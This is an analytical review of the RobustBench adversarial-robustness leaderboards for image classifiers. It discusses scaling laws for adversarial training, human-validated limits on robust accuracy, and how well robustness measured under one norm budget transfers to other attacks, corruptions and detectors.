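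Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network on 300 million synthetic images and no original CIFAR-10 images. It reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, beating every earlier record. The synthetic images must therefore contain nearly everything a robust classifier can use from the originals. A real image still seems more useful for training than a synthetic one from an older generator. Rebuffi and colleagues, using the same network and CutMix in both cases, got 66.56% with extra real images and 64.20% with 1 million synthetic ones.

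But the method that reached 58.04% with CIFAR-10 alone has the same cross as the record holder, which used 300 million additional pictures. The column also doesn't show what the generator was trained on or how much computation it took to train and run. The choice of generator can also bring in a little outside information, because researchers usually judge generators by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of generated and real pictures using a network trained on ImageNet.

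RobustBench appears to apply its extra-data label inconsistently. It marks the two MeanSparse entries as using extra data and the networks they build on as using none, although MeanSparse adds no images. Readers would learn more from the numbers of real and synthetic images used, and from what data the image generator was trained on, than from a tick or a cross.

### Scaling laws for adversarial training

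Bartoldson and colleagues ran something close to a controlled experiment. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on synthetic images of different quality. They varied the quality by using three generators and changing how many steps one of them took to produce an image. This gave seven kinds of dataset, with FIDs from 35.54 for the worst to 1.65 for the best. An FID of zero would mean that the generated images match the real ones on this measure.

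They trained on 5, 10, 30, 70 and 100 million images for four of the seven kinds of data, and on 5, 10 and 30 million for the other three. With rare exceptions, they trained each network on each image only once. The experiment covered 233 combinations of network and dataset and took more than 10²² arithmetic operations.

They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images. If *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training images and *F* the FID, their main version amounts to

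$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+F)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+F)^{\epsilon}$$

with A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24, β = 0.23, ζ = −0.28 and ε = 0.16. (Here β and ε are fitted exponents, unrelated to the TRADES weight and the norm budget.) The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the dataset grows. The third depends only on image quality, so it sets a limit that scaling alone cannot pass.

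The record network has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million examples, counting repeats. If F is 1.65, the three terms are about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56. The researchers' conversion from loss to accuracy turns their sum into a predicted accuracy of about 73.7%. That prediction is for a PGD attack that tends to leave accuracy about one point higher than AutoAttack does. The network scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, so it did slightly better than predicted.

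The same numbers imply that further scaling would raise accuracy slowly. Doubling the images would remove only about 15% of the second term and add roughly 0.8 points of accuracy. Doubling the network would add about 0.7 points. Doubling both would take four times the computation and add about 1.5 points.

The computation for one training run is close to

$$C \approx 7822\, N D$$

operations. For language models the usual factor is 6. Image networks apply each parameter at many positions in the picture, which accounts for most of the difference, and adversarial training multiplies the work by nine. An ordinary training step takes about as much computation as classifying the picture three times. An adversarial step takes 27 times that of a single classification: 21 to make the adversarial example with ten PGD steps, and 6 to calculate the TRADES loss and its gradient.

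The formula gives about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations for the record network, roughly a thirtieth of what Bartoldson and colleagues estimate for Llama-7B, a language model trained on a trillion words and word fragments. The record network only sorts tiny pictures into ten classes. At the speed they assume in estimating the time for a far larger run on 25,000 high-end GPUs, it would need about 40 days on one such GPU, and real training rarely reaches that speed. A large laboratory can easily afford this, but a university group that wants to compare twenty ideas at that scale may not be able to.

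#### A smaller network that beat the record

The scaling law also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation, C, between network size and data. With good synthetic images, both should grow at about the same rate, with network size proportional to C^0.48 and the number of images to C^0.52. With poor images, more of the computation should go to the network, because additional images help less. For the worst generator, an alternative version of the analysis gave exponents of 0.73 for the network and 0.27 for the images.

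By this standard, Wang and colleagues had used too large a network and too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a WideResNet-82-8 with the same amount of computation. It has 79 million parameters, compared with 267 million for the earlier record holder, and they trained it on 300 million synthetic images instead of 50 million. It scored 71.59%, 0.90 points above the 70.69% of Wang and colleagues, and needs less than a third of the computation to run. Bartoldson's team also found that they could match the old score with 20% less computation for training and 70% less for classifying images.

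This is a clear gain in efficiency. The rest of the new record came mostly from using more computation. By the formula above, the final network took nearly seven times as much computation as the WideResNet-82-8 and scored 2.12 points higher.

The law covers only one dataset and one family of networks, and the fit leaves out small networks trained on very large sets of good images, because they did worse than the formula predicts. Each network saw each image only once, so *D* is both the number of distinct images and the length of training, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Even so, three versions of the analysis indicated that the earlier record holder was too large for its computing budget, and the WideResNet-82-8 confirmed it.

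Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about computation in a smaller study, *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023). They fitted scaling laws without a term for image quality and found that additional computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. They had trouble reproducing some of the top methods exactly, which suggests that the scores also depend on small details of the training setup that a leaderboard can't show.

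### Do data and compute count as progress?

Critics can fairly say that later records were incremental gains from more data and computation. This is a serious problem if the leaderboard should show which ideas work best. The best training method for a WideResNet-34-10 without extra images ranks 39th, below many entries whose main advantage may be their data. A researcher with a good idea and a small budget will not come near the top, so readers who look only there will miss the idea.

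One reply is that the need for data is itself a discovery, and a useful one for anyone who wants a robust classifier. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that, for one simple kind of data, a single example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, while the number needed for a robust one grows roughly with the square root of the number of input values. The leaderboard entries suggest that something similar holds for real networks. It was also far from obvious that pictures from a generator trained on the same 50,000 images would add ten points to robust accuracy.

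Using the data well also took ideas. Carmon and colleagues had to label their pictures, Rebuffi and colleagues had to work out when augmentation helps, and Bartoldson and colleagues showed that earlier teams had divided their computation badly. The record network uses TRADES, weight averaging and a smooth activation function. Earlier researchers had tested all three with much smaller budgets.

These replies justify counting the record as progress in building robust classifiers under this threat model, but they don't justify using the leaderboard to rank training methods. The fixed comparisons are much better evidence for ranking methods, and they show rapid improvement until 2020 and very little afterwards. A new record should count in favour of a new method only if the same network, trained on the same images for the same time, does worse without it.

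### No new entries after 2024

As of April 2026, the newest entries on both the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ and ImageNet leaderboards were from 2024.

In the year to August 2025, people still opened five requests on the project's code page to add a model, though some of these may concern models from 2024. But maintenance slowed. Croce and colleagues last changed the code on 31 March 2025, and about eleven months later the project page showed no further changes. They have not archived the project, they still invite new entries in its instructions, and users downloaded one version of the software about 2,000 times a month in 2025. The evidence suggests a lapse in maintenance more than a loss of interest, but five requests in a year is not many for a field that produces so many papers.

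The top score on the board is therefore no longer reliably the highest anyone has reported. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% on CIFAR-10 and 44.07% on CIFAR-100 at the usual budget of 8/255. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. Researchers had long thought this design unsuitable for robust training on small datasets. Wu and colleagues trained theirs on pictures from a diffusion model. Their transformer has a third as many parameters as the WideResNet-70-16 it replaced as the best network.

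They describe the CIFAR-10 result as an improvement of 3.9 points over the previous best. That gain matches a baseline of 71.07%, from Peng and colleagues, but the leaderboard already had a result of 73.71%, so the gain over the record is about 1.3 points. Because both the architecture and the training run changed, the result again doesn't show how much the transformer itself contributed.

A still higher figure comes from *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, which replaces the last layer of existing robust networks with one that classifies a picture by its distance from a typical example of each class. On the record network, robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. The typical examples depend partly on the other pictures in the same batch and on a step that blocks the true gradient. The paper acknowledges that this masks gradients and uses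 an attack designed to get around the masking. The result still needs an independent test, because SODEF and MeanSparse also seemed to improve a leading network until other attacks removed the gain.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports that training very large networks on images collected from the web substantially improved on earlier ImageNet results. The paper is also missing from the leaderboard. It criticizes adversarial training research for staying with small networks and tiny images while the rest of machine learning moved to far larger models.

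Much of the research on new methods has stayed there. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a small module to ResNet-18 and WideResNet-34-10 and kept the training settings of earlier work. On a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training, the module raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 49.12% to 58.66%, but under AutoAttack only from 44.28% to 47.28%. This comparison isolates the module's effect far better than a new record would. The AutoAttack score is about five points below the 52.48% that another ResNet-18 trained without extra images had reached on the leaderboard in 2022.

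## How high a score is possible

The best network on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ board fails on more than a quarter of the test images. The seriousness of this depends on how many of those failures a good classifier could avoid. RobustBench counts an error whenever the network's label differs from the original one, which assumes that no change within the allowed budget alters what the picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues found several hundred test images for which this assumption seems to fail, and they estimate that scores cannot rise much above 90%.

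### Valid and invalid images

An adversarial image is valid if it still shows its original class. If an attack changes an image of a horse so much that people see a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is marked wrong even though it agrees with them. A score of 100% is the right target only if every allowed change to every test image leaves the image valid.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, put this formally. Let $O(x)$ be the label that people give an image, or ⊥ if they cannot name a class. For an image *x* with label *y*, the smallest change that turns it into another class has size

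$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : O(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}.$$

If the budget is at least this large, no classifier can both agree with people on every altered version of the image and count as robust on that image.

They demonstrated the problem on MNIST's handwritten digits, with an ℓ∞ budget of 102 steps out of 255. One network was proven to keep the correct label on at least 87% of test images under any change within that budget. The team altered 100 digits within the budget, using the nearest digit of another class as a guide, and asked people to label the results. The network gave the original label for 96% of them but agreed with people on only 63%. The proof was correct, but many of the altered images no longer looked like the original digit to people. On 50 digits that one of the researchers altered by hand, the network agreed with people on 12%.

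The CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is about a thirteenth as large, and researchers generally considered it safe. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) assume that no change of that size alters the label a person would give. They place the first doubtful cases at 16/255, where one of their frog images partly resembles a deer, and say that many images change class at 32/255.

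The spacing of CIFAR-10 images does not rule out a perfect score. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each test image to the nearest training image of another class. The smallest distance was about 56 steps, while two images each changed by up to 8 steps can meet only if they start at most 16 apart. They also prove that if all images of different classes are at least twice the budget apart, some classifier labels every image correctly under every allowed change.

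Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, developed a way to calculate the best possible result for any finite dataset. Their method links images of different classes whose allowed changes overlap, since no classifier can be certain to get all of them right, then finds the lowest total error. Adversarial training fell well short of that optimum. But both calculations treat the original label as correct for every change within the budget, so they cannot detect invalid images.

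### Where the fitted curve levels off

Part of the evidence for a ceiling comes from the scaling law that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to their training runs. In that law, some loss remains however large the network and the dataset become. The team converts the loss *L* to accuracy with a straight line fitted to its results:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

With perfect images, the remaining loss is 0.48, which gives an accuracy of 89.8%. A second version of the law, in which poor images limit the benefit of a larger dataset, leaves a loss of 0.52. The table converts losses to accuracies for both versions. The middle column assumes 10²⁵ operations, about 7,000 times the computation used for the record network.

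| Version of the law | Synthetic images | Accuracy at 10²⁵ operations | Accuracy with unlimited computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | from an existing generator | 80.0% | 83.8% |
| Main version | perfect | 86.0% | 89.8% |
| Second version | from an existing generator | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| Second version | perfect | 83.8% | 86.8% |

The often-quoted limit of 90% assumes better images than any generator in the study could make. With existing generators, robust accuracy levels off near 84%. All these figures would be about one percentage point lower under AutoAttack.

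The team estimates that, even with perfect images, reaching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs. The best use of that computation, under the main version of the law, would be a network with about 3 trillion parameters trained on about 45 trillion images. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) cites this study and the earlier one by Debenedetti and colleagues for the conclusion that scale alone is not a full solution in computer vision.

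The estimate of 10³⁰ is almost nine orders of magnitude beyond the team's largest run, so a slight bend in the true curve could change it enormously. A different architecture, such as the vision transformer of Wu and colleagues, could also have a different limit. The fit also doesn't explain why the loss stops falling. Invalid images would cause this, but so would a weakness in the training method that more data can't fix.

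### What people saw in the altered images

To look for invalid images, the team saved the 2,629 altered test images that the record network got wrong. Three team members labelled each image with one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text, was the fourth rater. The three people then labelled the unaltered versions.

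On average, the people labelled about 64% of the altered images correctly, roughly 25 percentage points less than for the unaltered ones. GPT-4 got 44% of the altered images right. If the people also correctly labelled all 7,371 images that the network got right, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%.

Bartoldson and colleagues treat the closeness of the human figure to the scaling-law limit of 89.8% as support for both. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second version of the scaling law gives 86.8% and the human figure includes mistakes unrelated to the attack. The raters mislabelled about 11% of the unaltered versions, or roughly 290 images, which would account for about 3 of the 9.5 points that people lost. Many of the images were hard even before the attack, when the network misclassified 632 of them. *How Does Bayes Error Limit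 Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) cites an earlier relabelling of CIFAR-10 in which annotators left more than a third of the images with uncertain labels.

The team counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one rater did so with high confidence. The rule is meant to keep lucky guesses from validating an unrecognizable image. It left 1,902 valid images and 727 invalid ones.

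About 39% of the invalid images are what the team calls deceptive: the network and most of the human raters chose the same wrong class. One horse, for instance, had come to look like a dog. The others are ambiguous and show no clear object. The full test set then divides as follows, with the last two counts worked out from the percentage:

| Result under attack | Images | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|
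| Network correct | 7,371 | 73.71% |
| Network wrong, image valid | 1,902 | 19.02% |
| Network wrong, image ambiguous | about 443 | 4.4% |
| Network wrong, image deceptive | about 284 | 2.8% |

### The corrected score

Removing the invalid images leaves 10,000 − 727 = 9,273, of which the network labels 7,371 correctly:

$$\frac{7371}{9273} = 79.49\%$$

Estimated human accuracy on the same images is 96.46%. The correction raises the network's score by almost six points, more than twice the gain that set the record, but the network is still 17 points below the human estimate.

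The corrected score probably overstates the network's robustness. The raters saw only one altered version of each image, and Auto-PGD tries to maximize the loss, not to find the smallest change that fools the network. For some of the 727 images, a milder change might have fooled the network while leaving the picture recognizable. Dropping such an image leaves a real error out of the score. A better correction would keep all 10,000 images and check whether any valid change fools the network. Based on the raters' judgments, the result would lie between 73.71%, if such a change exists for all 727 images, and 80.98%, if it exists for none.

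The correction also applies to only one network. An attack on another model produces different images, so people would have to label a new set for each entry. Nobody can use the 727 images to correct the rest of the leaderboard or to change its order.

### How well the ceiling holds up

There were only three raters, all from the team that proposed the ceiling. The team acknowledged the small number and put some of the images in a public online quiz so that others could add to the estimate. The rule for validity could also err in either direction, because it counts an image as valid if one rater recognizes it confidently, even if it misleads the other two, and as invalid if nobody could recognize it even before the attack.

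The comparison with people is also unequal. The raters saw images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the network. Nobody searched for changes that would fool the raters, who would presumably have done worse if someone had. The 90.46% figure is therefore not a human robust accuracy in the leaderboard's sense. Bartoldson and colleagues make the same point in a footnote.

Independent evidence supports the idea that attacks on robust networks can change what people see. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered photographs to fool either an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one. They showed each picture for a fifth of a second to online participants, who chose among nine categories such as dog, frog and crab. Changes made against the ordinary network hardly affected people's choices. With an ℓ2 budget of 30, changes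 made against one robust network led people to choose a different category about 90% of the time. When the changes targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Showing the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

But these changes were larger than the leaderboards allow. A budget of 30, spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of each photograph, comes to about 20 steps per value, compared with 8 on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard and 4 on the ImageNet one. Changes also had to be about twice as large to affect people as to affect the robust networks. The experiment makes it more believable that deceptive images exist on CIFAR-10, but it doesn't show how common they are. It also suggests that the share of invalid images depends on the network being attacked, and that a test that was fair to the weak defenses of 2018 may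 be less fair to the best current ones.

Attacks used in training can also change what a picture shows. In one example from Bartoldson and colleagues, the ten-step training attack turned a horse into something between a horse and a dog, but the network would still be trained to label it a horse. If such pictures are common, adversarial training teaches some wrong labels, and removing those pictures might raise the highest robust accuracy it can reach. The team had only preliminary results on this.

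Later work offers mostly indirect evidence about the highest possible score. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports showing a lecture audience two pictures altered within 8/255. Given a short list of classes, the audience mostly mistook a house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the attacked model had. Because the two pictures were chosen, they show that some altered pictures can mislead people as well as models, but not how common such pictures are.

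Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, take nearly the opposite view, stating that the changes that fool networks do not fool people. They measured the variety among images that a network confidently assigns to one class. For an undefended CIFAR-10 network, these images vary along about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real pictures of a class vary along only about 10 to 20. The number of dimensions was lower for more robust networks, but even the best of the 18 they tested remained far from the human range. These measurements count against the idea that robust networks now see much as people do, but they are compatible with a few hundred images being invalid, since they concern networks and not human raters.

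In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested that idea with 60 people. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed, and asked people which of the two classes each picture showed. The four networks used to make the pictures agreed with people about half the time, no better than chance. Another 17 robust networks from RobustBench agreed with individual participants on 67.3% of judgments, while participants agreed with each other on 81.3%. Among those 17, the networks with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with people more often. The pictures were not small alterations of real photographs, so the result can't be used to estimate how many leaderboard images are invalid. But it shows that sharing people's mistakes on deceptive images doesn't mean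 a robust network classifies images as people do in general.

A rival estimate of the ceiling shows how much these figures depend on their assumptions. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, start from the uncertainty in the labels and calculate how much more the classes overlap when each image stands for every image within its perturbation budget. They conclude that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49% at a budget of 2/255. Yet the record network keeps 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255, four times that budget. Accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the two figures could both be correct. But AutoAttack would have to be missing errors on at least 6% of the test images, far more than stronger attacks have found on ordinary adversarially trained networks. The estimate more likely overstates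 how much the classes overlap.

### Reading scores near the top

The ceiling changes little for the scores now on the leaderboard. The record network falls 26.29 points short of 100%. Invalid images account for 7.27 of those points. The other 19.02, or 72% of the gap, are mistakes on images that at least some raters could still recognize, so a gain from 74% to 76% can be a real improvement.

The ceiling would matter more for a network that scored above 90%. If the raters were right about the 727 images, a classifier that failed on all of them could score at most 92.73%. It could score higher without contradicting people by keeping the original label on the ambiguous images, where people see no clear class. But to score above about 97%, it would have to answer "horse" for some pictures in which most raters saw a dog. At that level, a higher score could mean a worse classifier, as it did on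 MNIST.

Checking for this can take little work. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses a different attack, which lays geometric patterns over pictures, and had six people label small samples at each level of difficulty. Their accuracy stayed above 93%, which is good evidence that the pictures were still valid. RobustBench has no such check, so its scores count a model's error on an image that would also fool people the same as any other error.

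## What one norm and one budget leave out

The third premise is that the norm budget reflects something we want from a classifier. Critics argue that one norm and one budget is too narrow a test because real attackers don't limit themselves to small ℓ∞ changes, a model that resists those changes may fail under others, and ranking by one setting leads researchers to focus on it. There is good evidence for the first two claims but little for the third.

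### Attackers who ignore the budget

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) ask which real attackers would have to keep their changes small. They define an adversarial example as any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, which is broader than RobustBench's definition, and they sort attackers by how much freedom each has.

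| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, changed so that nobody can tell | No convincing case |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks ordinary to a person | A disguise that beats face recognition while guards look on |
| Any input that carries the required content | Spam, or malware that still has to work |
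| Any input at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

People who stream pirated boxing matches crop the video or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind the visible change. Spammers often draw an image from scratch, so there is no original to measure a change against. The small-norm threat model comes closest to requiring that changes be invisible, the only limit for which Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real product or service where it made sense. Many attackers gain from being less noticeable, but an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one.

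Defense papers often cited the example of someone slightly altering a stop sign to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants a crash could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which works every time and takes no knowledge of machine learning.

A norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but it changes many colour values by far more than 8 steps. Two pictures can be at the same ℓ2 distance from an original even though one looks almost identical to it and the other looks badly damaged.

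This critique covers only research that claims to improve security, and other aims may justify the same threat model. Even against freer attackers, the score carries some information. Let Δ be the set of changes that the leaderboard allows, and Δ′ a larger set that contains it. Every change in Δ that fools the model is also in Δ′, so

$$\text{robust accuracy under } \Delta' \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy under } \Delta .$$

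The record-holding network keeps at most 73.71% accuracy under small changes, so it cannot do better against an attacker who may also crop, bend or repaint the picture. How much worse a model does against this attacker depends on how well its robustness carries over to the other changes. Croce and colleagues call small-norm robustness "necessary but not sufficient" and warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use.

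### Robustness under other norms

Scionis and colleagues attacked 20 CIFAR-10 networks under several norms, including some that the designers had not trained against. One of these was the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the colour values. An ℓ1 budget of 12 lets the attacker change 12 colour values across their whole range, or all 3,072 by about 1/255 of that range each. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack on 1,000 test images.

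| Network | Trained against | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | ℓ∞ | 67.8% | 71.1% | 11.3% |
| Gowal and colleagues | ℓ∞ | 66.5% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Rade and colleagues | ℓ∞ | 57.6% | 65.7% | 5.3% |
| Rade and colleagues | ℓ2 | 44.1% | 77.1% | 43.1% |
| Jiang and colleagues | ℓ1 | 35.5% | 62.2% | 52.0% |
| Maini and colleagues | all three | 35.5% | 58.9% | 41.3% |

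The ℓ∞-trained networks do well under the ℓ2 budget but lose most of their accuracy under the ℓ1 budget. The attacks used in training changed each colour value by at most 8 steps, while an ℓ1 attacker can change a few values by up to 255.

The two networks by Rade and colleagues are both ResNet-18s, so comparing them comes fairly close to isolating the effect of the training norm, although other training details may differ. The ℓ2-trained network is 13.5 points worse under ℓ∞, but 11.4 points better under ℓ2 and 37.8 points better under ℓ1. Someone who chose between them by ℓ∞ score alone would get the network that does worse under both ℓ2 and ℓ1.

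Robustness carried over better across norms on ImageNet. Scionis and colleagues tested ten ImageNet networks, all trained against ℓ∞ attacks, and also used the ℓ0 norm, which limits how many parts of the image can change. Three networks by Singh and colleagues ranked in the top four under every norm. The ℓ∞ ranking was therefore a fair guide to the rankings under the other norms, at least among these ten networks.

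Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, reports a similar weakness in ten networks from the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard. On average, accuracy under the most damaging norm was 23.5 points lower than under ℓ∞. This figure deserves little weight:

- The abstract describes 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but the results section puts that gap at 11.2 points.
- Talluri lists four or five budgets for each norm without stating which ones produced the figure.
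- The list of networks gives one by Pang and colleagues a score of 71.07%, which on RobustBench belongs to the redesigned network by Peng and colleagues.

The three ℓ∞-trained networks in the table above lost between 52 and 57 points under ℓ1, more than twice as much as Talluri found. Talluri used smaller budgets and relied on a single older attack for the ℓ1 test. Both studies show that ℓ∞-trained networks are vulnerable to ℓ1 changes, but only the results of Scionis and colleagues give a usable idea of how vulnerable.

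### Attacks absent from training

Norms measure independent changes to colour values, but an attacker can also bend a picture or shift its colours. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, built a leaderboard for such cases. They tested 16 CIFAR-10 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, which makes 180 attacks. The nine types comprise:

- changes within ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits;
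- colour shifts;
- small movements of individual pixels;
- elastic distortions, which stretch and bend the picture;
- two attacks that alter the picture in the compressed form used by JPEG files;
- changes limited by LPIPS, a distance meant to match human perception.

Kang, Sun and colleagues designed the elastic and JPEG attacks in 2019 to test models on attacks that the models' designers had not foreseen. None of the 16 models had trained on all the attacks in the test.

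Strong attacks lower everyone's accuracy, so the researchers compare each model with a specialist. For an attack *P*, a model *h* gets the ratio

$$\mathrm{CR}(h,P) = 100 \times \frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^*(P)},$$

where acc(*h*, *P*) is the model's accuracy under the attack and acc*(*P*) is the accuracy of ResNet-18s trained specifically against it. If the specialists keep 60% and the model keeps 30%, the ratio is 50. One ranking averages this ratio over all attacks, and another takes the lowest.

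A network trained on ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes with extra data had the best average, 67.76. A network that Rebuffi and colleagues had trained only against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5 averaged 65.44. Its training covered less than 3% of the tests, yet it beat several methods designed for multiple attacks. Small-norm training therefore carries over quite well on average.

In the worst case, robustness hardly carries over for any method in the test. The highest worst-case ratio was 3.30. Since no specialist can exceed 100% accuracy, even that model's accuracy was at most 3.3% against at least one attack, while random guessing among ten classes gives 10%. Elastic distortions were among the hardest attacks. The best average ratio against them was 38.48, achieved by a network from Rebuffi and colleagues that had trained only against ℓ∞ changes.

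The worst-case result depends on which 180 attacks the researchers chose. The comparison also uses different specialist networks for different attacks, and nobody has shown that one network could match them all, so a ratio of 100 in every test may be impossible. But a score near 3 shows that the models have at least one severe weakness that does not show up in their other scores.

Dai and colleagues also trained ResNets to see what would help, mainly against LPIPS changes. A million synthetic images raised the average ratio but made little difference to the worst case. The two smaller networks generally did better than the two larger ones. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst case, because the networks became weaker against elastic distortions. Most of the later RobustBench records relied on extra images, larger networks and longer training, none of which improved resistance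 to the worst attack in these experiments.

### Corruptions and shifted data

The evidence for RobustBench comes from changes in the pictures that happen without an attacker. Croce and colleagues tested their collected CIFAR-10 models on pictures with common corruptions, newly collected pictures that resemble the original test set, and pictures from a different source. Models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to classify more of these pictures correctly. They were also more robust when the researchers attacked the shifted pictures within the usual budget.

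These correlations do not show that robustness caused the improvement. Robust accuracy often rose together with clean accuracy, which itself improves results on similar images, and extra training data can raise both.

The case is stronger for corruptions. Robust models, especially those trained under ℓ2, tended to do significantly better than the undefended network on corrupted images. They were less accurate on clean images, so better clean accuracy cannot explain the gain. Small-norm training seems to protect against accidental noise and blur, but it gives little protection against an attacker who searches for the most harmful distortion.

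### Where the entries went

The growth of the boards is consistent with the criticism that rankings draw researchers toward the settings they use. Between 2021 and 2026, the three ℓ∞ boards grew from a combined 83 models to 166, while the ℓ2 board grew from 18 to 20.

Croce and colleagues named other threat models that might get their own leaderboards: changes to a few pixels or a small patch, several norms at once, corruptions chosen by an attacker, and attacks not seen in training. Five years later, there were still only the original four attack leaderboards.

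Research had concentrated on small-norm attacks before the leaderboards existed. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty recent papers used the same rules, in which the attacker gets a random test input and may change it only within a small norm. Croce and colleagues started their leaderboards with ℓ∞ and ℓ2 because researchers already studied those norms most. To find out whether the leaderboards narrowed the field further, someone would have to count papers by threat model before and after 2020. Counting leaderboard entries wouldn't show this, because a defense against elastic distortions, for example, has no leaderboard to enter.

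Attacks may have become similarly specialized. At the standard budgets, the attacks that Scionis and colleagues combined lowered accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack under ℓ2 and 0.6 points more under ℓ1, but 0.2 points less under ℓ∞. Scionis and colleagues suggest that ℓ∞ attacks have little room left to improve because researchers have relied on that norm so heavily. Published scores for other norms may therefore be somewhat less exact.

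### An attack that a simple detector catches

Another objection is that the leaderboard's attack is unrealistically strong. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that AutoAttack at 8/255 alters images so much that a simple program can detect the altered ones.

The detector uses a Fourier transform to break a picture down into patterns of different fineness and measure the strength of each. A standard classifier, such as a random forest, then learns to tell attacked pictures from clean ones by these strengths. One version of the detector uses only the picture, and another also uses the network's internal features.

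Lorenz and colleagues trained an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on each of several datasets, attacked it in six ways and counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network and escaped the detector:

$$\text{success under detection} = \text{share of attacks that fool the network} \times \text{share that the detector misses}$$

The table gives CIFAR-10 results for the random forest whose only input is the image. DeepFool and the attack by Carlini and Wagner both search for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify an image.

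| Attack | Fools the network | Missed by detector | Success under detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoAttack, 4/255 | 100% | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| AutoAttack, 2/255 | 94.41% | 10.33% | 9.75% |
| AutoAttack, 1/255 | 56.39% | 26.33% | 14.85% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 100% | 42.67% | 42.67% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 53.33% | 53.33% |

A smaller budget makes AutoAttack harder to detect but less likely to fool the network. At every budget in the table, it did much worse than the two attacks that minimize the change. AutoAttack also became easier to detect at higher resolution. On ImageNet images reduced to 32, 64 and 128 pixels across, the detector missed 11%, 4.33% and 0.67% of the attacks at a budget of 8/255. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that such a strong benchmark could hold back methods that would be useful in practice.

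The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because the network had no adversarial training. A change of 1/255 fooled it on more than half of the images, but AutoAttack does not try to keep changes small and could use the full 8/255. DeepFool needed only tiny changes, and its images were so close to the originals that the detector did little better than chance. On a robust network, any attack needs larger changes, which might make DeepFool's images easy to detect too. Lorenz and colleagues did not test this.

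They also did not attack the detector. It was trained on pictures produced by known attacks, so the attacker in effect moved first. RobustBench assumes that the attacker moves second, after studying the finished defense. Gilmer and colleagues recall that Carlini and Wagner had already broken many detectors this way. An attacker who knows this detector could look for a change that fools both it and the classifier.

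Detectors can also flag clean pictures by mistake. The reported percentages suggest that the CIFAR-10 test used 300 attacked pictures. If it used the same number of clean ones, the random forest that caught every AutoAttack picture also wrongly flagged about 23 clean pictures, or nearly 8% of them.

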